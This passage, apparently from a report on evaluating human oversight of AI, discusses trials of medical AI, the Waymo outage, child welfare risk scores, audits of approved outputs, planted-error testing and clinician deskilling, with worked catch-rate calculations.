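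The higher detection rate is also hard to interpret. Two groups of this size should contain about the same number of women with cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI-supported group and 355 in the other. Screening detected 76 more cancers with AI support, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have surfaced in that time. Some may have been slow-growing cancers caught early, which would be a benefit, and some might never have caused harm. Chance may also have played a part. This is another missing-outcome problem, because once doctors treat a cancer, nobody learns how it would have developed untreated. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's analyses covered overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

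MASAI randomised mammograms rather than radiologists, so the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. This kept differences in skill between radiologists from distorting the comparison. But by Wang and Baiocchi's argument, it also means that radiologists who spent much of the 20-month trial working with AI did the standard screening. If this dulled their unaided reading, the 73.8% for standard screening is lower than it would have been in a hospital without AI, and the trial overstates the benefit of AI. If the AI's marks instead taught them what to look for, the trial understates the benefit. The published results do not show which happened, if either.

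A radiologist reading alone who saw a score of 2 had to decide whether to believe it. Nobody has reported a catch rate for wrong AI scores, such as how often radiologists detected a cancer that the AI had scored low. The trial shows that this configuration worked well overall, but not how much the radiologists' checking, the marks, the scores and the instruction to call back the riskiest 1% each contributed. A hospital that copied only the cheapest part, reading most images once, could not count on the same result.

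The trial's setting was also favourable in some ways, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly highly experienced radiologists. Another Swedish study tested a different arrangement, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. The detection rate was about the same as with two radiologists (1.04 times as high). In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each image, adding AI support raised the detection rate from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools these two studies with MASAI and gets a detection rate 1.13 times as high with AI, but advises readers not to use the figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

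## Why results before release differ from results in use

A system can do well in tests and still disappoint once an organisation adopts it, because organisations rarely use the same configuration that the testers studied. As already discussed, people adapt to a system as they use it, and the public doesn't ask a chatbot questions in the way they are asked in a benchmark. There are several other differences, and not all of them make results in use worse.

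### Clinicians who stopped using the device

An accuracy test applies the AI to every patient, but doctors can leave it unused once it is in service. This happened with an AI stethoscope that records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, then reports whether the patient may have heart failure, valve disease or an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation. An earlier London accuracy study, *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, had suggested that clinicians might keep using such a device because it upgrades a tool they already use every day.

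*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 96 British general practices to receive the stethoscope and training, and 109 to carry on as before. After 12 months, the practices with the stethoscope were diagnosing heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so there was no sign of a benefit.

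Clinicians hardly used the AI stethoscope. In a year, the 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each, in practices with more than 700,000 patients. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports that Kelshiker blamed the low use on extra steps and poor links to electronic health records.

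An overseer's tools can catch fewer errors in use than in tests because people don't always use them. If overseers open only 20% of the cases they are supposed to check, and catch 80% of the errors in those, they catch 16% of errors overall. A scenario test in which everyone opens every case would give a catch rate of 80%. Limited live use can reveal this gap if it lasts beyond the first few weeks of enthusiasm and the testers log how often people use the system when they could.

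### Why the results among actual users don't settle the matter

Patients examined with the stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to be newly diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the other practices. The figure was 3.45 for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 for valve disease. The BBC and the Guardian reported results of this kind in August 2025, five months before the main result appeared. The statistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that this comparison is no longer randomised.

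The trial randomly assigned the stethoscope to practices, but doctors chose which patients to use it on. A doctor who suspects heart failure is more likely both to use the stethoscope and to order a blood test, so these patients would have had more diagnoses anyway. The researchers matched them with similar patients, but they could match only on what was in the records, not on anything else the doctor noticed. The comparison patients had seen someone face to face at least once, though not necessarily for a heart examination. The researchers could also link the records of only about half the patients examined with the stethoscope.

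A rough calculation suggests that the device did not cause all of the difference. At most 1.8% of patients in the practices with the device were examined with it. If these patients had average risk and the device multiplied their diagnoses by 2.33, total diagnoses would have risen by about 2.4% (1.8% × 1.33), just above the top of the trial's interval. But they were probably at higher risk than average. At three times the average risk, the rise would have been about 7%, which is hard to reconcile with the main result, even allowing for the many patients who were examined partway through the year. The main result is still consistent with a smaller benefit from the device.

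So the trial is fairly clear evidence about the effect of handing out the device in this way, but poor evidence about what the device does when doctors use it. A trial could measure that by randomising after doctors had chosen which patients to examine with the stethoscope. The software would show the AI's result for half of those patients, picked at random, and hide it for the rest. The doctors' suspicions would then be about the same in both groups.

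AI has increased diagnoses in primary care where it took less effort to use. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a trial with 120 primary care teams in which an AI read patients' electrocardiograms. Teams with the AI diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for teams without it. In the blog post *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, Pillay attributes the contrast with TRICORDER to integration, because the alert appeared automatically in the patient's record. That is plausible, though the trials also differed in country, device and the diagnosis they counted.

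### Poor light and slow internet in Thai clinics

Google's AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, is an early and well-documented case of working conditions hindering a system's use. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. The nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the AI was supposed to give an answer in ten minutes, instead of the up to ten weeks patients waited for a specialist's opinion.

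Google's medical AI was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory, and its designers had made it reject blurred or dark images to keep its accuracy high. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the AI rejected more than a fifth of the images in clinics, where nurses saw dozens of patients an hour and often worked in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse believed there was no sign of disease. Uploading images was also slow, and one nurse said her clinic had managed only ten patients in two hours.

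*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, an earlier comparison, used images of gradable quality, so rejected photographs could not count against the AI. Rejections matter in Thailand because it had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes and aimed to screen 60% of them each year. If a fifth of those 2.7 million people needed a specialist because of a bad photograph, each specialist would get 2,700 extra patients a year.

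Later studies found that accuracy remained high in use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covered 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai primary care sites. The AI detected 91.4% of cases that threatened vision, while specialists looking at the same images detected 84.8%. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the AI detected 97.0% of severe cases in a random sample from about 600,000 screenings.

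The AI still rejected images, however. In the Indian sample it found 20.9% of images ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the human graders, and among people over 60 about a third of images were ungradable. The 97.0% excludes these images and any on which the three graders could not agree. The Indian clinics referred patients with ungradable images to a specialist, so the rejections do not make the system a bad one, but a clinic planning its staffing needs to know the rejection rate as well as the 97.0%.

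A test can find this out by using the clinic's own room, camera and internet connection, and by counting "no result" as an outcome. Testers should also check what staff are allowed to do when the system rejects an image. The nurses in Thailand often had an opinion about a rejected image but no authority to act on it, and Google's team later considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases.

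### Errors that are too rare to look for

People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something.

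Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

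Suppose that overseers of an AI behave in the same way. A tester plants errors in half of 1,000 outputs, and the overseers catch 88% of the errors and reject 10% of the correct outputs. In service, the AI is wrong in 1% of cases. The last column assumes that the overseers can tell correct outputs from wrong ones as well as before (a d′ of about 2.5) but have become more reluctant to reject.

| | Test, 50% wrong | Service, 1% wrong, if the test's rates held | Service, 1% wrong, after people adjust |
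|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 440 | 88 | 70 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 12 | 30 |
| Right outputs rejected | 50 | 990 | about 265 |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 90% | 8% | 21% |

The test predicts 12 missed errors in 10,000 outputs, but the real number is 30. People become more reluctant to reject outputs because otherwise about eleven out of twelve of their rejections would be wrong (middle column). By the threshold formula given earlier, this change makes sense unless a missed error is much worse than a false override.

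How far this carries over to overseeing AI is uncertain. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. An undo button might therefore help in fast work. The mammogram study changed the setting as well as the share of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Unlike these participants, however, an overseer sees an answer the AI has already given, which is a reason to accept it.

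Testing at the real error rate takes a lot of reviewing. At 1%, the test with 59 planted errors described earlier would take nearly 200 hours. It is quicker to give the same errors to different groups of overseers at rates of, say, 50%, 10% and 3%, and see how steeply the catch rate falls. If d′ stays the same and only the criterion moves, clearer instructions about which mistakes are worse may help. If d′ falls as well, people have probably stopped paying attention.

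### Being watched, with nothing at stake

Taking part in a test changes people's behaviour in two opposing ways. They know someone is watching, which usually makes them more careful. Srigley and colleagues (2014) tracked hand-sanitiser dispensers electronically in a hospital and found that staff used them about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. But people in a test also know that no patient will suffer if they make a mistake, which can make them less careful.

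For mammograms, the second effect may be stronger. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists read mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The radiologists decided as usual whether to call each woman back. On average, they had done significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and their results in the clinic had also varied less from one radiologist to another.

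The design is good because it compares the same people on the same images, but it may make their performance in the clinic look better than it was. A hospital is more likely to find out about a cancer if the radiologist called the woman back, so a collection of known cancers will tend to contain those that radiologists caught.

Later evidence on the laboratory effect is mixed. The study by Evans and colleagues suggests the opposite effect, since radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, but the share of cases with cancer also differed. *Screening Mammography: Test Set Data Can Reasonably Describe Actual Clinical Reporting* (Soh and colleagues, 2013), an Australian study, is more reassuring, as its title indicates. I don't think this evidence can show whether a given laboratory score is too high or too low. Performance also varied more between radiologists in Gur's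 laboratory than in the clinic, which is another reason not to use such a test to decide which overseers are good enough.

Both mammogram designs would work for testing how well people oversee AI. Testers can slip cases with known answers into real work, with a safeguard that stops a planted error from reaching anyone. Or they can take outputs that overseers have already accepted or rejected at work, show them again in a test some months later, and compare the two sets of decisions.

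### When everyone needs the overseer at once

Organisations tend to staff oversight for average demand, which works as long as requests arrive independently. Suppose each of a robotaxi company's 1,000 cars asks a remote agent for help once every two hours. An answer takes one minute, so the requests keep about eight agents busy, and the company puts 12 on duty. If requests arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about three seconds.

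Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and half the cars ask for help within ten minutes. The agents answer 120 of the 500 requests in that time, and the last car in the queue waits another 32 minutes. A test in normal traffic, however long, would have shown a wait of three seconds. If the questions are harder than usual and take two minutes each, the last car waits 73 minutes instead of 32. Keeping every wait below two minutes would take 42 agents, even if the questions were no harder than usual.

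On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

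Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and that Waymo suspended its service until the following afternoon. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once.

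More details came out at a city hearing in March. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

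Staffing ratios are weak evidence of whether a company could cope. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, since agents only answer questions and do not watch the cars continuously. Answering requests one at a time also works poorly in a jam. A commentary by Stanford CIS, a law school centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so it could matter which car got help first.

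Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions its cars send to agents. It can now alert the cars to a widespread outage, so that they cross dark junctions without sending a question. In the example, if four out of five questions could be resolved in the car, 12 agents would keep up. But this also removes the human check just when conditions are unusual. Whether that is a loss depends on how often an agent's answer differed from what the car was going to do, and Waymo's account of the outage doesn't include that figure.

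The company can also put fewer cars on the road. It did so before a storm in November 2026 and then paused the service, but at least two cars still got stuck, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. San Francisco's mayor had asked in July for state standards for major events and emergencies, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

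After the power cut, Koopman argued that regulators should demand some proof that a company can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted them to require backup remote staff (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). One form of proof would be a drill that sends simulated requests to the real night shift at ten or fifty times the normal rate. Testers should record the longest wait as well as the average, and plant some errors in the requests, because agents with 400 cars in the queue may start to approve everything.

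### Keen volunteers, local habits and a different AI

People who volunteer for a test tend to like the system or be good at using it. In TRICORDER, Pillay reports, one practice made nearly a fifth of all the recordings. Testers who had recruited only that practice for a pilot would have concluded that doctors were happy to use the device. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* describes another study of an AI stethoscope, in which the AI found 12 of 13 cases of valve disease and an ordinary stethoscope found 6. But trained study coordinators used the AI device, so the result doesn't show how well family doctors would do with it. A tester who wants to know how ordinary staff would do has to draw names from the rota, including people who would rather not take part.

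Local habits and incentives can also undo a good result. Since 2011, judges in Kentucky have had to consider a risk score when they set bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the law changed how judges set bail but led to only a small rise in releases, and that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. The judges' incentives had stayed the same, since newspapers may report a mistaken release but seldom report a mistaken detention. Testers can look for this problem by including a site that did not ask for the system and following it long enough to see whether old habits return.

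The AI may also have changed since the test. Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a system can make it worse. Even an update that makes the AI more accurate can make the AI and its overseers less reliable together, because the overseers have learned which kinds of case the old version gets wrong. Suppose the old version makes 10 errors in 100 cases, all on handwritten forms. The overseers know this and catch 9. The new version makes only 6 errors, but 3 of them are on printed forms, which nobody checks closely any more. If the overseers catch only the 3 errors on handwritten forms, missed errors rise from 1 to 3. Testing the new version alone would show accuracy rising by four percentage points. After an update, testers should therefore collect examples of the new version's errors and repeat at least a short scenario test with them.

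### When people do better at work than in the test

Laboratory experiments usually give the overseer the same information as the AI, or less, but people at work often know things the AI does not. The best evidence that this extra knowledge helps comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected abuse or neglect decide whether to send an investigator. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare services. The staff also know what the caller has just told them, which the score does not take into account.

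For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, much as a test with planted errors would. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The nursing students in the earlier scenario test did much worse with misleading predictions, but they had only a screen of data, while the county's staff could weigh the score against the call and the family's records.

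Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of decisions in the same county. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation was 9%, but would have been 20% if staff had always followed the tool. In interviews, staff said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what the tool leaves out.

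A smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were right, and Cheng and colleagues found more mixed results for accuracy. The selective labels problem also arises here, for children whose cases the county did not investigate. *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2022) reports a randomised trial in another US county that partly avoids these problems by counting injuries. In the trial, fewer of the reported children later needed hospital treatment for injuries when staff had access to a similar tool.

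A scenario test that left out the phone call would probably have underestimated how many errors Allegheny's staff catch. Testers can check for this by running the same cases in two versions, one with only the AI's inputs on the screen and one with a recording of the call, the full file and permission to look things up. If the catch rate is much higher in the second version, the overseers depend on that context, and the organisation should be wary of moving them to a remote desk or cutting the time they have to read the file.

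## Checking oversight once the system is in service

A test before release lasts weeks or months, but people may oversee the system for years afterwards. In that time the AI, the cases and the overseers can all change. The catch rate and the false override rate still matter most, but they are harder to measure because nobody has marked in advance which outputs are wrong.

### What a log of rejections leaves out

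A log shows which outputs the overseers rejected, but not which wrong outputs they approved. Suppose a hospital's overseers reject 300 of 10,000 outputs in three months, and a second reader confirms that all 300 were wrong. The log would look the same if they had missed 20 other errors or 2,000. If rejections fall to 200 in the next three months, the log can't show whether the AI improved or the overseers stopped reading. Approval logs for coding agents have the same gap.

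To fill the gap, someone has to check a sample of what the overseers approved:

1. Draw 300 outputs at random from the 9,700 approved ones.
2. Have independent experts judge them. Mixing in some rejected outputs keeps the experts from assuming that a colleague has already approved everything.
3. Count the errors among the approved outputs. Here there are 6, or 2%.
4. Apply that rate to all the approved outputs: 2% of 9,700 is 194 missed errors.

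The catch rate is then

confirmed rejections ÷ (confirmed rejections + estimated missed errors) = 300 ÷ (300 + 194) = 61%

This figure is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on only six errors. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 300 runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, which means between 72 and 417 missed errors and a catch rate between 42% and 81%. Auditing 1,200 outputs and finding 24 errors would narrow the catch rate to 51–71%. An audit of 300 that found no errors would show only that the catch rate was above about 76%.

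An audit of this size also can't show why rejections dropped to 200. If the AI made as many errors as before and the overseers caught fewer of them, a new audit of 300 should find about nine errors. If the AI improved and the overseers were as good as before, the audit should find about four. Chance could easily produce either number in both cases, so the hospital would need a larger audit or several rounds.

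Auditors can get more from the same effort by sampling more heavily where they expect errors. Suppose the AI reported low confidence in 1,000 of the approved outputs, and these contain 150 of the 194 missed errors. If the auditors draw 110 cases from that group and 190 from the rest, multiply each group's error rate by its size, and add the results, the estimate will be about as precise as one from a random audit of 600. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how uncertain a brain-bleed detector is about each scan. The tool is meant to warn doctors, but its estimates could also help auditors choose their sample.

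Auditors miss errors too. If they notice only 80% of the errors in their sample, the 6 they found represent about 7.5 actual errors, and the catch rate is 55% rather than 61%. In some jobs, the right answer is known only months later, if ever. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, lists auditing with delayed or scarce answers among the problems researchers still need to solve.

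### Planted errors in live work

Audits find missed errors late, and auditors have to read many correct outputs to find a few wrong ones. Testers who plant errors know from the start which outputs are wrong. Airports have long tested security officers this way, because real bombs and guns turn up so rarely that an officer's record of finding them is almost no guide to skill.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software tests airport screeners by merging an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library into the image of a passenger's real bag. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, and the software records a hit or a miss. A screener who spots the fake threat learns immediately that it was fake. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum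 must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

The hit rate is the share of fake threats that screeners catch. It was 88% at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, and between about 80% and 90% in earlier research. Outsiders can't compare it with the catch rate for real threats, because the official performance data are secret.

Some fakes are easy to recognise, which is one reason to doubt the score. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, and 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. For example, a gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Fakes among loose items in a tray had such problems 65% of the time, compared with only 8% for those in bags.

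The effect on the score may be modest. Even if screeners caught all of the flawed 34%, they would still have to catch about 82% of the rest to reach 88% overall. They probably recognise fewer fakes at work than in the study, where they knew that every image contained one and had time to look for flaws. It would be worse if screeners learned to search for floating guns instead of real ones. The equivalent in a hospital might be a planted error in the record of a patient no nurse on the ward has met.

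### Do planted errors keep people alert?

Planted errors may also improve the performance they measure. As described earlier, people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, and planting makes it appear more often. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this on students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

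The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the researchers varied how often they planted each letter. The more often they planted a letter, the more students improved at finding it, and there was little sign of a benefit for a letter they never planted. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planting drew students' attention towards shapes like the planted letter. A hospital that planted only wrong drug doses might therefore make its staff better at catching wrong doses, but no better at noticing that the AI had mixed up two patients.

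The experiment also used far more planted targets than a workplace could. The students saw 50 for every 250 ordinary displays, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. There is less evidence from real airports. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. These results are encouraging, but the data are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain lasts or applies to real threats.

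Audits are the best source of new examples for testers who plant the kinds of errors an AI makes. When auditors find an error that overseers missed, testers can plant similar ones in the following months. This also keeps overseers from becoming familiar with the planted errors.

### The cost of planting, and how to do it safely

Suppose a department of ten overseers plants 50 errors a month and each takes two minutes to review. Reviewing them takes only 20 hours a year, but people may also take longer over everything else. In Becker's first experiment, students took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no target when the task included extra displays with feedback. Some of that time may be the extra care that testers want, but the same slowdown would add about 400 hours a year in a department that spends 5,000 on review.

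Fifty plants a month are enough to track the department's catch rate but too few to judge individuals. Someone who catches four of the five they see in a month could have a true catch rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%, so a manager who disciplines people on monthly scores will mostly be punishing them for bad luck. After a year, catching 48 out of 60 would narrow the range to between 68% and 89%.

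At an airport, the planted gun is only an image on the screen, so nobody is in danger if a screener misses it, though the screener must still check the real bag afterwards. A planted AI error is more dangerous because an approved output can change someone's treatment. The software should briefly hold every approved output, compare it with a list of planted errors that is hidden from overseers, and replace any planted error with the correct version before the output reaches anyone else. If the list is unavailable, the software should not release any outputs.

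That safeguard stops a planted error from taking effect when someone approves it, but not from spreading in conversation. A doctor who reads a planted "no bleeding" result on a brain scan might tell a colleague before approving the report. The hospital could instead mix old cases into the queue, as in the mammogram study described earlier, so that no current patient's care depends on the answer. Where staff act within seconds, as with some sepsis alerts, a drill is safer than a planted error.

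### Testing people without the AI

Audits and planted errors measure how well people perform with the AI's output in front of them, so they can't reveal a loss of unaided skill, the negative skilling effect described earlier. This loss matters even while the system is running, because people without the skill may stop recognising the AI's mistakes. The best-known evidence of this skill loss comes from colonoscopy.

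In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, so that doctors could get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

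| | Before AI arrived, no AI | After AI arrived, AI off | After AI arrived, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per procedure did not change.

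The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, and the centres' caseload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study included 795 colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and 1,382 from after. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients less likely to have adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test these explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

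The last column of the table is a reason to doubt that lost skill explains the drop. A loss of unaided skill should lower detection mainly on days without AI, while a heavier caseload or different patients would lower it on all days. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than before it was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. In earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that those trials exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had also become worse at working without AI.

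The fall also varied between centres and between doctors. One centre's rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, and an unusually high rate will often come down by itself. Without that centre, the fall is 4.5 points and, by a simple calculation, no longer statistically significant. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study is a good reason to check for deskilling, but weak evidence of its size. Data from Polish centres that had no AI in the same months would have shown how much the suspension alone mattered.

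### What later colonoscopy studies found

A larger Norwegian trial did not find deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
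|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the AI's removal differed significantly from those before it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a true fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a smaller loss than the Polish one. The AI hadn't helped them, and people may lose less skill when they hardly rely on a tool. The inexperienced doctors had been in the study for about two years on average by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

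Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant than the Norwegian one to a hospital whose system fails for one morning.

Other evidence is somewhat reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura et al. in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal, but doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of quality,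 but the study covered only six doctors.

A hospital can check this by switching the AI off on randomly chosen days, where ordinary care without it is acceptable, and comparing the results with a baseline from before the AI arrived. It would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one. That is feasible for a group of centres but not for one doctor. A test on prepared cases would take less time but have the drawbacks of any scenario test.

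### When to test again

Any change to the human-AI configuration can make an old result unreliable, and some changes are easy to overlook.

| Change | Why the old catch rate may not hold | A sensible first check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Errors may move to cases that overseers no longer check closely | Plant errors that the new version really makes |
| New interface | A different layout can make people readier to approve | Run the same cases on the old and new screens |
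| New staff | The old result came from other people | Give newcomers planted errors before they work alone |
| Changed caseload | People have less time per case, or the AI sees cases it handles badly | Audit the new kinds of case more heavily |

A new model version is the most obvious reason to retest, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of governance, calls for renewed validation after any material update. But a hospital may not notice an update, since vendors can release them on their own schedule, as *Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post-Launch Control* points out. The paper adds that clinicians may start using a system for things its designers did not intend. It recommends recording a baseline, including override rates, on the day the system goes live and keeping the vendor's update logs. Each entry in the hospital's own log should also record which version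 produced the output.

The AI can also get worse without an update. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists new devices, coding systems and patient populations among the causes. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner, the model receives different images. Someone in the purchasing department would then need to know that a new scanner requires a new test.

Planted errors can reveal changes that nobody announced. Suppose the department that plants 50 errors a month normally catches 40 and decides to retest whenever it catches 33 or fewer. If the true catch rate is still 80% and each catch is independent, a false alarm will occur in about 1.4% of months, or about once in six years. If the rate has fallen to 60%, the alarm will go off in 84% of months. A limit of 36 would detect smaller falls but cause several times as many false alarms. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*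 treats the choice of measures that should trigger action as an open problem. Each organisation will have to weigh the burden of a retest against the harm from errors that go unnoticed.

### How often anyone checks

Published accounts suggest that few hospitals check oversight once a system is in service. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. In response, the researchers proposed a six-point checklist that covers the system from initial design to maintenance.

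Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live, which goes further than the finding. A deployment may have a formal mechanism that the study doesn't mention, especially if the study was about the model's accuracy. Yesil also doesn't identify the review, so readers can't check what counted as a formal mechanism. And 12 is a small number. Even if these were a random sample of deployments and none had such a mechanism, the true share with one could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

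Stanford HAI reports a related gap in radiology, where most AI systems in use lack robust performance monitoring. In Europe, the AI Act's monitoring duties may narrow that gap once they apply.

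## Overseeing software agents: approvals, interruptions and review

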